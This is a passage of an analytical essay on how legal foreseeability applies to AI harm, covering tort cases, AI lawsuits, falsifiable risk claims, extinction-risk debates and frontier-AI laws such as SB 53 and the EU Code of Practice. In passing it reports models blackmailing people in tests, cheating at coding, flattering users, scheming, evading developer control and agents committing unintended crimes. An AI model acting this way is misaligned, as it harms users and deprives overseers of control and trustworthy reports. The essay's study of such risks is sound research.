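Fixed categories would not solve the problem. In another case the note describes, ammonium nitrate fertilizer exploded during a fire on a ship in Texas. A US appeals court held that the fire damage was foreseeable but the explosion damage was not, although in *Hughes* the House of Lords had treated burning and explosion as the same kind of accident. The note defends both results, on the grounds that the lamp, tent and hole in *Hughes* together created a particular danger to children. It recommends deciding each case on its own facts, which is fair to the parties but gives little help in predicting rulings.

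Two of Owen's examples are closer to the misuse of an AI model, because in both, criminals turned a useful product into a weapon. In 1999 a US appeals court held that fertilizer manufacturers could not reasonably have foreseen the use of their products in the 1993 World Trade Center bombing. In 2003 a federal court in New York held that an aircraft manufacturer might reasonably have foreseen that an insecure cockpit would help hijackers and endanger people on the ground. The courts applied different states' laws, but it is hard to see how the meaning of "foreseeable" explains their different results.

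Owen still wants to keep the concept of foreseeability. He argues that we cannot blame people for a harm they could not have contemplated when they chose how to act, so any law based on fault must include some form of foresight. He asks what kind of harm someone should have had in mind, from what kind of hazard, and to what kind of person. These questions do not determine how broad each kind should be, but they prevent a plaintiff from being vague about the victim while being precise about the injury.

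### Asking why the conduct was careless

The *Restatement (Third)* uses a different test, the risk standard, under which a careless person is liable only for physical harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In a standard example that Zipursky uses, a father gives his child a loaded gun and the child drops it on somebody's foot. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might fire it. The injury did not result from that risk, since an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much, so the father is not liable for it. A simple foreseeability test would make him liable, because anyone could foresee that a child might drop a heavy object.

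A court applying the standard to *Hughes* would ask why it was careless to leave the manhole unguarded. One reason was that a child might play with a lamp and suffer burns, which is what happened. In *Doughty*, the known reason for care was the danger of a splash, but no splash hurt anybody. The standard doesn't remove the problem of description, since a lawyer for the Post Office could still say that the risk was of an ordinary paraffin fire. But the court must take its description from the reasons for care that existed before the accident, so there is less room to invent one that suits the result.

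A precaution may also prevent a harm unrelated to its purpose. *Negligence in the Air* (Hurd and Moore, 2002) discusses *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), in which a shipowner broke a law that required separate pens for animals, and a storm washed the plaintiff's sheep overboard. Pens would arguably have saved the sheep, but the plaintiff lost because the law was meant to stop the spread of disease.

Hurd and Moore reject the risk standard. They argue that whether conduct is careless depends on all of its risks, so it makes no sense to single out one risk as the one that made it careless. They also object that the standard lets blameworthy people avoid paying for harm they have caused. Zipursky, by contrast, thinks the standard works best if negligence is a wrong done to particular people.

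The first objection has some force for general-purpose models. Releasing a model might be careless because of the combined risk of fraud, intrusions and bad medical advice, even if none of these alone would have justified delaying the release. The *Restatement* partly answers the objection by having courts start with all the harms a jury could rely on to find the conduct careless. The plaintiff's injury must then be among them.

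The gun example has a close parallel in AI. Suppose a developer carelessly releases a model that can break into company networks, and a novice uses it to write a blackmail letter. A model with no hacking ability could have written the same letter, so the victim's loss did not result from the risk that made the release careless. Evaluators make a similar comparison when they measure uplift.

### Lawsuits over AI models

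Developers often cannot predict what a model will do, but Rane argues that this should not protect them from liability. If certain models are known to behave erratically, then erratic behavior is itself a foreseeable risk, even if the particular disaster that results is not foreseeable. She compares a developer who pleads unpredictability to the defendant in *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), who ignored his neighbor's repeated warnings that his haystack was a fire hazard. When it burned down the neighbor's property, he claimed that he had not been intelligent enough to foresee the fire, but the court made him pay.

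This is a good answer to a developer who says that nobody could have predicted a particular output. It goes too far as a general rule, because erratic behavior is not a kind of harm, and almost any injury involving a model could follow from it. The court in *Daniels* considered a more definite danger, a gasoline explosion in a room with a lighted heater. A claim about AI needs to be similarly specific, for example that a customer-service chatbot will invent a company policy and a customer will lose money by relying on it.

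The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered foreseeability at a very general level in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia had sued the maker of Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters, along with its founders and Google. Her 14-year-old son had died by suicide after months of using the app. According to her complaint, he had become addicted to it and believed that one of the characters was real. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing in part that they owed the boy no duty of care.

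The judge rejected Garcia's argument that the company had a duty because it controlled the app, since she had cited no authority for it. But under a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, a duty arises whenever someone creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and is in a position to control it. The judge found that releasing the app to the public had created such a risk, and pointed to Garcia's many allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers. One allegation was that Google employees had raised concerns that people might read too much meaning into a language model's text.

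The ruling shows that a plaintiff can establish a duty without a specific causal chain, at least in Florida and at an early stage. (The *Restatement* discourages courts from using foreseeability to decide duty, so that juries can judge how foreseeable a harm was.) The judge had to take Garcia's allegations as true, so the ruling did not decide whether the defendants were careless or caused the death. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that the case settled before the court reached the merits.

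How specifically a harm must be described is also at issue in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and wounded six. Prosecutors say that ChatGPT advised the suspected gunman on the place, time and weapon. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026. "OpenAI knew this would happen," she said in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), which also reported the company's denial of wrongdoing. In its motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing about the gunman's plan and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. By October, the parties were also disputing whether the First Amendment protects OpenAI, as Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports.

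Both statements about foresight could be true. A company may expect some of its users to ask for help with a shooting even if it does not know who they are or what they intend. How much it needs to know depends on the precaution the plaintiff says it should have taken. Warning the police would have required OpenAI to have information about a particular user, while training a model to refuse such requests would only have required it to expect that somebody would make them.

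Joshi's side makes both types of argument. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes an allegation that OpenAI should have realized from the suspect's inputs that mass casualties would follow. News From The States reports a broader argument, that the responses were "the foreseeable result" of a system designed to keep users engaged. Not knowing his plan is a better defense for OpenAI against the first argument than the second, although Joshi would still have to prove that a safer design was possible and would have made a difference.

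Foreseeability is simpler to judge when the company knows who the user is, as in an April 2026 order from a California court. A woman told the court that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan threats and violence against her. OpenAI had already suspended his account, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that the judge ordered it to stay locked until a further hearing. Because the order applied to one account, the court did not have to decide what users in general might do.

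Other rulings in 2026 settle little about foreseeability. In April a federal judge let a case against OpenAI over a murder-suicide proceed, but Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* shows that the dispute was about overlap with a case in state court. In March a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. That verdict may encourage people suing AI companies, though it concerned social media. But in August the California Supreme Court rejected a proposed duty on drug companies to develop an alternative medicine faster. The majority found the duty unworkable, according to *No Duty to Innovate*, a commentary by Reed Smith, a law firm that welcomed the decision.

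On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI on a different basis. Their main allegation is that the company made unfounded claims of safety while its products were harmful (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The alleged harms include encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage violence and suicide. The states also raise concerns about "rogue" agents that commit computer crimes the user did not intend, and Iowa brings a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

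The states still have to prove these allegations. Their main claim depends less on whether OpenAI could have foreseen a particular injury than on whether its public statements matched what it knew. Telling parents that a product is safe is a general claim about future harm, so evidence about many different kinds of injury may count against that claim.

### What risk assessors can take from the cases

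Risk assessors can adopt the rule about the manner of harm almost unchanged. If a developer should have expected novices to use its model for damaging intrusions, it can't defend itself by arguing that nobody could have predicted the route one of them took. Reid's collapsing ceiling usefully qualifies this rule, because an AI model may play only an incidental part in a harm that something else caused. For example, an intrusion in which the attacker used a model just to translate an email is weak evidence for a claim about the model's hacking ability.

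Assessors can also borrow the method of starting from the precaution, which determines how specific a claim must be. They can support refusing hacking requests without naming the attacker or the victim, but to support suspending somebody's account they have to identify that person and give evidence of what they are likely to do. Owen's questions about harm, hazard and person help to fill in the rest of the claim. For intrusions, the harm might be financial loss, the hazard a model's ability to exploit weaknesses in networks, and the person a company with ordinary defences.

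The rule that the extent of the harm need not be foreseeable does not apply to risk assessment. A court can ignore the unexpected severity of the boy's burns when it decides who is liable, but severity is half of the definition of risk. An assessor who predicts intrusions without saying whether they will cost thousands or billions has left out much of what a developer needs to know.

Courts also have an advantage over assessors because they look back at one event and know how it ended. Lawyers can try out descriptions of what happened until one fits. Assessors need a description that covers events that haven't happened yet, and they have to choose it themselves or take it from a statute such as California's SB 53. Hindsight can make an accident look more predictable than it was, so a ruling that a harm was foreseeable is poor evidence that anyone could have forecast it.

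A court decides whether a particular defendant must pay a particular plaintiff, while an assessor estimates how often a class of harm will occur. Fairness to the injured person is part of the court's decision. In *Hughes*, Pearce said that demanding too much precision about foreseeability would be unfair to the boy. That is a good reason to compensate him, but it does not make an explosion more probable. The assessor's estimate also has to include cases that never reach a court because the victim cannot identify the attacker or the attack fails.

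## Writing a risk claim that evidence could refute

An assessor who writes a claim in advance can easily word it so that it would be true whatever happened. The table gives the claim about novice intruders at five levels of abstraction.

| Claim | What would count against it | Who could check | Decision it could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model could do harm. | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| The model could contribute to cyber harm. | Almost nothing, since one fraudulent email written with its help would make it true | Anyone could confirm it, but nobody could refute it | Whether to test the model's hacking ability |
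| People without security training will succeed with the model at intrusions they fail at without it. | A trial in which people do no better with the model | An evaluator with volunteers and a practice network | Whether to release the model, and whether it should refuse hacking requests |
| Novices who want money will use the model to break into small companies they could not otherwise have broken into, costing each more than $100,000. | Few or no such losses | Insurers, incident response firms and police | How closely to monitor accounts, and whether to warn small companies |
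| A named man will use the model to break into a named hospital on March 14, 2027. | No break-in that day | The hospital | Whether to suspend his account and warn the hospital |

The vaguest claim, that an AI model could do harm, is also true of a kettle, so it is no reason to treat the two differently. A developer can use the claim about cyber harm to decide what to test, but that claim is equally true of a search engine.

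An experiment could count against the claim about people without security training. That claim also takes a position on whether AI mainly makes skilled attackers more efficient or enables novices, which experts still dispute for chemical and biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An assessor who wrote "attackers" instead would avoid the question, but the developer would not know whether to worry about a few thousand professionals or anyone with an account.

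The claim about the hospital is the easiest to check but the least useful, because if no attack happens on March 14, we still wouldn't know whether novices can break into hospitals.

### Checking the wording

An assessor can ask five questions about any draft.

| Question | Could do harm | Could contribute to cyber harm | Untrained people succeed where they failed | Novices rob small companies | Named attacker, hospital and date |
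|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could any result refute it? | No | No | Only if it says how many people | Only if it has a deadline | Yes |
| Does it distinguish one model from another? | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Hardly |
| Does it state a threshold and a deadline that two strangers would judge alike? | No | No | No | A size of loss, but no number of companies or deadline | Yes |
| Does it survive a change of incidental detail? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
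| Does it point to a safeguard? | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes | For one hospital only |

None of the claims passes on every count. The one about small companies comes closest.

A claim needs a comparison with what people can already do if it is to distinguish one model from another. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, requires an outcome to be "net new" before the developer considers the risk, meaning that it could not be achieved with existing tools at the same scale, at the same cost or by the same kind of attacker. The hospital claim distinguishes models poorly because whether one man attacks on one day depends mostly on him rather than on the model.

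The question about two strangers comes from decision analysis, where it is called the clarity or clairvoyance test. Ronald Howard, who devised it, imagined a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the past and future but has no judgment. A claim passes if the clairvoyant could say whether it came true without asking what the words mean. "A novice caused serious damage" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask who counts as a novice and how much damage is serious. The NCSC's 2024 forecast that AI would lower the barrier for novices also fails, because it had a two-year horizon but did not specify how much lower the barrier would be.

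The phrase "could not otherwise have broken into" is harder to fix, because even someone who knew everything that happened could not be sure what would have happened without the model. It is probably best to split the claim in two. A trial that gives the model to only some of the volunteers can measure the difference it makes, and companies' losses can be counted separately.

An assessor can identify incidental details by changing one detail at a time and checking whether the reasons for expecting an intrusion stay the same. They do if the hospital becomes a law firm, or if March becomes April, so neither detail belongs in the claim. "Small companies" may belong, because small companies often have weaker defenses.

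The framework that requires risks to be "net new" also counts a risk as plausible only if the developer can identify a causal pathway and at least one scenario that it can simulate. This gives evaluators something to test, but a simulation tests only its own scenario, and novices who fail at one simulated intrusion may succeed at another. The developer also ignores any risk for which nobody has written a scenario. The evaluation scored the developer 10% for justifying its exclusions, which included loss of control over AI. It is better to use scenarios to test a claim about a class of harm, without requiring a scenario before the claim can be made.

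A claim points to a safeguard if someone who believed it would know what to do differently. For example, if untrained people depend on the model, that is a reason to make it refuse their requests. If small companies are the likely victims, a developer or a government can warn them.

### Why failed searches prove so little

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses unicorns and swans to explain Popper's views on testing. Nobody can conclusively show that "unicorns exist" is false, because there is always somewhere else to look. One black swan would refute "all swans are white", although nobody can conclusively verify that claim.

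A single successful intrusion proves that some path to harm exists, and so refutes the claim that none does. The attacker who breached 14 companies provided this proof for the models he used. No number of failed searches can prove that no path exists, so they cannot refute the claim that one does. RAND's trial with the chatbots of August 2025 was a failed search, and an AI agent solved the same challenges eight months later.

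A search that finds no dangerous capability can still be good evidence of safety. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's argument that a model which fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, a model may answer questions about biology without being able to help a novice make a weapon. Inferring safety from failure works if the test is easier than the real activity and the evaluators have elicited the model's best performance. Because evaluators may fall short of that, *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating results as lower bounds on the model's capability and leaving a margin for error.

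The asymmetry also makes the burden of proof important. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Righetti assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, whereas Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety". Policymakers who bear the burden may have to wait for an example of harm, while developers who bear it can keep testing forever without proving that no path to harm exists.

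Developers can strengthen their case with other kinds of evidence. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) criticizes Google DeepMind for relying almost entirely on behavioral tests to argue that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals). Traditional safety engineers combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. That combination is more convincing, but it still cannot show that no path to harm exists unless the system is fully specified.

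### Putting limits on the claim

Risk claims and safety claims become testable once they state a population, a period and a probability. Suppose one assessor says at least 20% of people without security training could break into a certain practice network within a day using the model, and another says at most 1% could. If the success rate were 20%, the chance that 20 volunteers would all fail is 0.8²⁰, or about 1.2%, so 20 failures would be strong evidence against the higher figure. If the success rate were 1%, the chance of two or more successes would be about 1.7%, so two successes would be strong evidence against the lower figure, but one success would not settle the dispute.

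Showing that a success rate is low takes many volunteers. Even if the true rate were 1%, there would be about a 5% chance that 300 volunteers would all fail. If 100,000 people tried to break into companies, a 1% success rate would mean 1,000 successful intruders. The result applies only to people like the volunteers, networks like the practice one, and the tools available at the time of the test.

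With similar limits, the claim about small companies might read:

*In 2027, at least 50 US companies with fewer than 250 employees will each lose more than $100,000 to an intruder who used this model and had never taken a security course or held a security job. Probability: 70%.*

Somebody would have to decide which records to use and who rules on doubtful cases, since insurers rarely know an intruder's education. A count of 12 would not refute the forecast on its own, because 70% forecasts should fail three times in ten. But if an assessor made twenty separate 70% forecasts and only five came true, instead of about fourteen, it would be hard to keep trusting the assessor.

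Forecasters should also state which safeguards they are assuming. If the developer believes the forecast and blocks hacking requests, there may be few losses, and a correct warning will look like a false alarm. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* proposes testing the model both with and without its safeguards, which helps distinguish the model's full capabilities from those users can access with the safeguards in place.

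### Are claims of catastrophe unfalsifiable?

Some critics say that no evidence could refute warnings of an AI catastrophe. In a June 2023 essay published by his investment firm, a16z, Marc Andreessen asked, "What is the testable hypothesis? What would falsify the hypothesis?" He also asked how anyone would know that danger was near, and complained that people usually answered that nobody could prove a catastrophe wouldn't happen.

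Andreessen's complaint is fair when a warning gives no date or probability. But an untestable claim may still be true, so the complaint is no reason to think the danger is unreal. His own view, that AI will no more come alive than a toaster will, is a claim about every future AI system. Like the claim that all swans are white, it cannot be proved by the examples seen so far.

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, founders of the AI company Mechanize, make a more careful version of the charge against Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The book argues that current training methods will give AI systems preferences very unlike ours, and that sufficiently powerful systems will kill everyone while pursuing them. Barnett and his co-authors accept that demanding a hostile superintelligence as evidence would be unreasonable, but they call the theory "functionally unfalsifiable"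 if it predicts nothing about earlier systems. They point out that one could always suspect a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office, but that the suspicion is implausible without specific evidence.

Asking for predictions about earlier systems is reasonable. But Barnett and colleagues also argue that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AI systems plotting to kill everyone, and that people rarely if ever catch them doing so. If the theory does predict this, it is falsifiable, and the evidence so far counts against it. Barnett and colleagues reply that Yudkowsky and Soares have always said new evidence was compatible with their views, either by reinterpreting old claims or because the claims were vague from the start.

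S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that no existing model could survive without people or take over the world, so current models may have no reason to try. This is a good explanation for why we haven't seen models plotting to take over. But if both sides expect weak models to behave harmlessly, that behavior isn't evidence for either side.

The two sides also disagree about evidence they both accept. Yudkowsky and Soares see signs of alien motives in models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding and flattered users. Barnett and his co-authors call this behavior distinctly human, while S.K. calls one model's obsession with spirals alien. Even perfect knowledge of the future would not settle the disagreement, because nobody has said how to tell an alien motive from a human one. Both sides would do better to predict how often each new model will break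 a stated rule in a fixed set of situations where it appears able to get away with it.

In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader objected that Barnett and colleagues insist on empirical evidence alone. The objection is not quite fair, since their essay also discusses the theory, including whether training an AI system resembles evolution. A good theoretical argument can justify concern before any data exist, but its supporters should still say which findings would weaken it.

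*From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026), a paper on overseeing AI agents, lists its claims in an appendix. The appendix marks each claim as critical, supporting or peripheral, depending on how much of the argument would fail without it, and grades the evidence. For the most exposed claims, it also states what would show them to be false. A similar list for Yudkowsky and Soares's book would let readers see whether any finding about today's models could refute a critical claim.

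More facts about today's models may do little by themselves to resolve disagreements about AI risk. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to compare arguments about existential risk by guests on Lex Fridman's podcast. In pairs of opposing arguments, an average of 40.1% of the root disagreements were about causes and 25.7% about forecasts, compared with 19.0% about current facts. For example, Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy differed over whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. Podcast guests don't represent all experts, but the result suggests that each side should say in advance what its account of the causes implies for the next few years.

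### Models too simple to be informative

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) examine the hypothesis that almost any goal would lead to human extinction if an AI system pursued it to the extreme. They ask whether theory could help where experiments are too dangerous, and they take no position on whether AI will cause extinction.

The argument they consider has four premises. People cannot specify their values perfectly, and an imperfect goal gives an AI system reasons to take its surroundings apart for resources. Extreme disruption of this kind would kill everyone, and a powerful enough system could get around any restrictions. From this they derive conditions that a simplified model of the world must meet if it is to tell us whether the argument works:

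- Things people care about, such as happiness and harm, are not basic elements of the model. A model in which the AI chooses between buttons marked "help" and "harm" fails.
- The AI can change or dismantle almost anything.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
- The AI has at least one possible way around restrictions: other agents or powerful processes that respond to its actions, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are themselves part of the environment, or features its designer did not know about.
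- Whoever built or chose the model was trying to represent the real problem with reasonable accuracy.

They add that rigorous theory requires that a team of outstanding experts be able to find the AI's near-optimal strategies and prove them near-optimal. Some versions of poker meet this requirement, but the real world does not.

Kovarik and colleagues reason that each condition makes a model more complex, so a model that meets them all may be too complex to analyze rigorously. Experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI. They conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to determine whether the risk of extinction from AI is real.

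The step from the conditions to unmanageable complexity is plausible but unproved. The paper's examples show that none of the conditions is redundant, but not that every model meeting all of them would be unmanageable. The step from unmanageable complexity to invisibility is weaker because, as the paper acknowledges, a model nobody can solve may still be useful for experiments. Weather forecasters also rely on models they cannot solve exactly.

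The conditions also apply to a model that has to assess the whole argument. Since the argument needs all four premises, refuting any one of them is enough to refute it, and that may require only a much simpler model. For example, a model used to study whether an AI system can escape its restrictions need not represent human extinction. Confirming the argument is harder because the premises may interact. Refuting it would not refute other arguments for extinction risk. Kovarik and his co-authors allow that the question might split into independent parts that people could study separately.

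*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly proposes replacing the question of how likely AI is to cause extinction with narrower ones, such as how likely essential functions are to survive or recover after a specified disruption. Researchers can study these questions, but the final estimate would still depend on assumptions about future conditions and changes nobody has observed.

Novice intrusions already happen and people can count them, so they are not invisible in this way. But it is still useful to derive from an argument the conditions that a test of it must meet. Kovarik and his co-authors illustrate this method with the argument that a rocket will miss the Moon because the Moon moves. Testing that argument requires a model in which the Moon moves, just as testing the argument that novices will get past a company's defenders requires a practice network with defenders.

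## Choosing the classes of harm

A well-worded claim covers one class of harm, but a general-purpose model could contribute to many, so a developer has to decide which classes to write claims about. Developers plan their tests and safeguards around the classes they list, and some laws create duties only for harms that fit a definition. Intrusions by novices fit some of these definitions but not others.

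### Five ways to draw a class

| Classes drawn by | Example of a class | What is easy to check | What the scheme tends to miss | Where novice intrusions go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of outcome | Incidents with more than 50 deaths | Whether a past event belongs | Small harms that add up | Outside, unless one intrusion is enormous |
| Domain | Cyber attacks | Whether the model can do specialists' tasks | Harms in domains nobody listed | Cyber attacks |
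| Source | Misuse | Which safeguards might help | Harms with two sources | Misuse |
| Model ability | Finding weaknesses in software | Scores on tests | Harms from a model's errors | Hacking ability, together with attacks by experts |
| Affected interest | Privacy | Who has suffered | How the harm came about | Split between privacy, safety and economic security |

The best way to classify harms depends on what the classes are for. A regulator that wants to ignore minor harms needs a measure of size, but an evaluator cannot run a test for "more than 50 deaths" and must instead test whether a model has a particular ability.

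Google DeepMind's paper on technical AGI safety classifies harms by their source. In *misuse*, a person uses a model to do harm. In *misalignment*, the model knowingly does something its developer did not intend, and in a *mistake*, it causes harm without realizing it. *Structural risks* come from interactions between people and systems, with no single one at fault. A company could lose its network in any of these ways: a novice orders a break-in, an agent breaks in to finish a legitimate task, an agent misreads an instruction and deletes the records, or two firms' automated defenses shut each other down. The company's loss may be the same in each case, but training the model to refuse criminals' requests would help only in the first.

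The MIT AI Risk Repository, a database launched in 2024, contains more than 700 risks drawn from 43 earlier classifications. It sorts them into seven domains, and also by whether a person or an AI system causes the harm, whether the harm is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after release. A novice's intrusion, for example, falls under malicious use and is an intentional harm that a person causes after release. The repository is a good place to look for overlooked risks, but the number of entries on a subject reflects how much people have written about it rather than how dangerous it is.

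Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds the existing groupings of catastrophic risks fairly subjective and describes each risk along seven dimensions instead:

- *Intent*: whether somebody means to do harm.
- *Competency*: whether the model succeeds at something people do not want or fails at something they do.
- *Entity*: whether the risk comes from people, AI or a combination.
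- *Polarity*: whether one agent is involved or several.
- *Linearity*: whether causes lead to effects in a simple chain or through feedback and cascades.
- *Reach*: whether the harm stays mostly with those directly involved or spreads to others.
- *Order*: whether the harm is a direct effect or a consequence of an earlier one.

These values allow 192 combinations, and Chin applies the scheme to only six risks, so an analyst could look for other risks by going through the unused combinations. The values also help identify safeguards. Chin lists customer identity checks as a safeguard against intentional harms, and maps of how agents interact as a safeguard against harms involving several agents. An intrusion by a novice with an AI agent would be classed as intentional, competent, a combination of human and AI, single-agent, linear, first-order, and external in reach because customers suffer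 too.

Analysts may still disagree about the values. Chin classifies the reach of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as internal, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's own definition because most victims of such an attack would have had no part in it.

### California's floor and closed list

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage "catastrophic risk". The law's text, the State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines this as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large harm. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cost over $1 billion in damaged or lost property. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

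- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The law's list of definitions doesn't include "foreseeable" or "material". But a developer doesn't need to describe a causal chain to show that a risk is catastrophic, because the law already describes in general terms how the harm could happen. It specifies what the model does and how severe the result is, but not who the attacker or victims are.

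Most intrusions by novices are far too small to qualify. If 50 companies each lost $100,000, the total would be $5 million, or half a percent of the property floor. The losses also would not be counted together, because each intrusion would be a separate incident. Even 2,000 unconnected intrusions costing $1 million each, or $2 billion in total, would fall outside the definition.

However, the floor applies to harm that might happen, so the size of a typical intrusion does not determine whether the floor is met. Suppose that one intrusion in 10,000 costs more than $1 billion and that a model enables 1,000 extra intrusions. If these are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the floor is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. A developer might reasonably call that risk material, but the law does not set a percentage at which a risk becomes material.

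The legislature's findings list AI-enabled hacking among the dangers, but the definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. A novice who gives an agent a target and leaves it unattended probably meets this condition, but one who approves every step probably does not, unless "meaningful" oversight requires understanding the steps. The definition may therefore cover an expert who leaves an agent alone but not a novice whom the model coaches throughout, even though the novice depends on the model far more. The weapons part of the definition has no oversight condition, so expert-level help is enough.

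The law also excludes risks from information that people can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (roughly, the law's term for a general-purpose model). This wording sensibly prevents developers from excusing themselves by pointing to one another's models. The law excludes lawful federal activity as well, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) adds that a loss of equity value is not property damage, so a fall in a company's share price after a breach would not count toward the $1 billion threshold.

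According to the committee, legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of "catastrophic risk". The merged definition links a model's capabilities to the amount of damage that results, which makes the class smaller but harder to test in a laboratory.

The threshold for reporting accidents is much lower. A developer must report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. It must also report some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, whether or not anybody is hurt. These reports could reveal small failures that fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk, though an ordinary intrusion by a novice would not have to be reported.

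California's Department of Technology has to review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The review covers which models and developers count as "frontier", but not which risks count as catastrophic, so adding a fourth route would probably require new legislation.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) shows the same definition in New York's RAISE Act. The wording comes from an amendment that replaced the act's original article, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that Illinois has passed a law with a nearly identical definition and the same starting date. A developer can therefore use one assessment of catastrophic risk in all three states, but all three laws will leave out any harm that doesn't fit one of California's routes.

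### Europe's open definition and four named risks

The EU's AI Act has no numerical floor for "systemic risk" and no list of routes. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, reproduces the definition. A systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
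- It has a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of harmful effects, either actual or "reasonably foreseeable", on any of five interests: fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security and society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on the model.

Foreseeability here concerns the effects, so a developer could recognize a systemic risk without knowing how the harm would come about. The definition can also cover widespread small harms, which California's single-incident rule excludes. But two assessors could easily disagree about whether an impact is "significant".

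The reference to the most advanced models creates another problem, because those models keep improving. Suppose that in April only the best model can guide a novice through an intrusion, but by December dozens can. On a literal reading, the risk might no longer be specific to high-impact capabilities, even though more novices could get that help.

The Code avoids this problem for four risks by naming them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must assess all four and search for others, starting from the five interests in the Act's definition and from examples such as risks to privacy, the environment and democratic processes. To help with the search, the Code lists 14 capabilities, 10 tendencies of models and 13 features of their design or surroundings that could be sources of risk. One feature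 is the number and motivation of people who might misuse the model.

Signatories first identify the risks, then write "appropriate" scenarios for each one, deciding for themselves how many to write and how much detail to include. A lack of scenarios is therefore no reason to leave a risk off the list.

The Code is stricter about the four named risks than about the rest. For each named risk, a signatory must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. For other risks, the signatory can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This is a sensible compromise, since it would be hard to define measurable tiers for a newly identified risk.

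Novice intrusions fit the Code's cyber class better than California's. The Code's class covers "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors". A model that equips thousands of novices does this, even though a single break-in at a small accounting firm is not a large-scale sophisticated attack. An assessor should therefore consider everyone the model might equip rather than the size of each intrusion.

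Developers can choose whether to follow the Code, but they must meet the obligations in the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them, for example by requesting information or recalling a model. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

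### Developers' own lists

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines its main classes of harm by model capability. It tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable to be included.

Intrusions by novices are plausible and fairly easy to measure, but they fall far short of OpenAI's standard for severity, which is thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If each intrusion cost a company $100,000, it would take two million victims to reach even $200 billion. OpenAI still tracks hacking ability because the same ability could contribute to far worse attacks. Testing for it will also produce evidence about novices, but a threshold set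 to prevent a national disaster may be too high to protect small companies.

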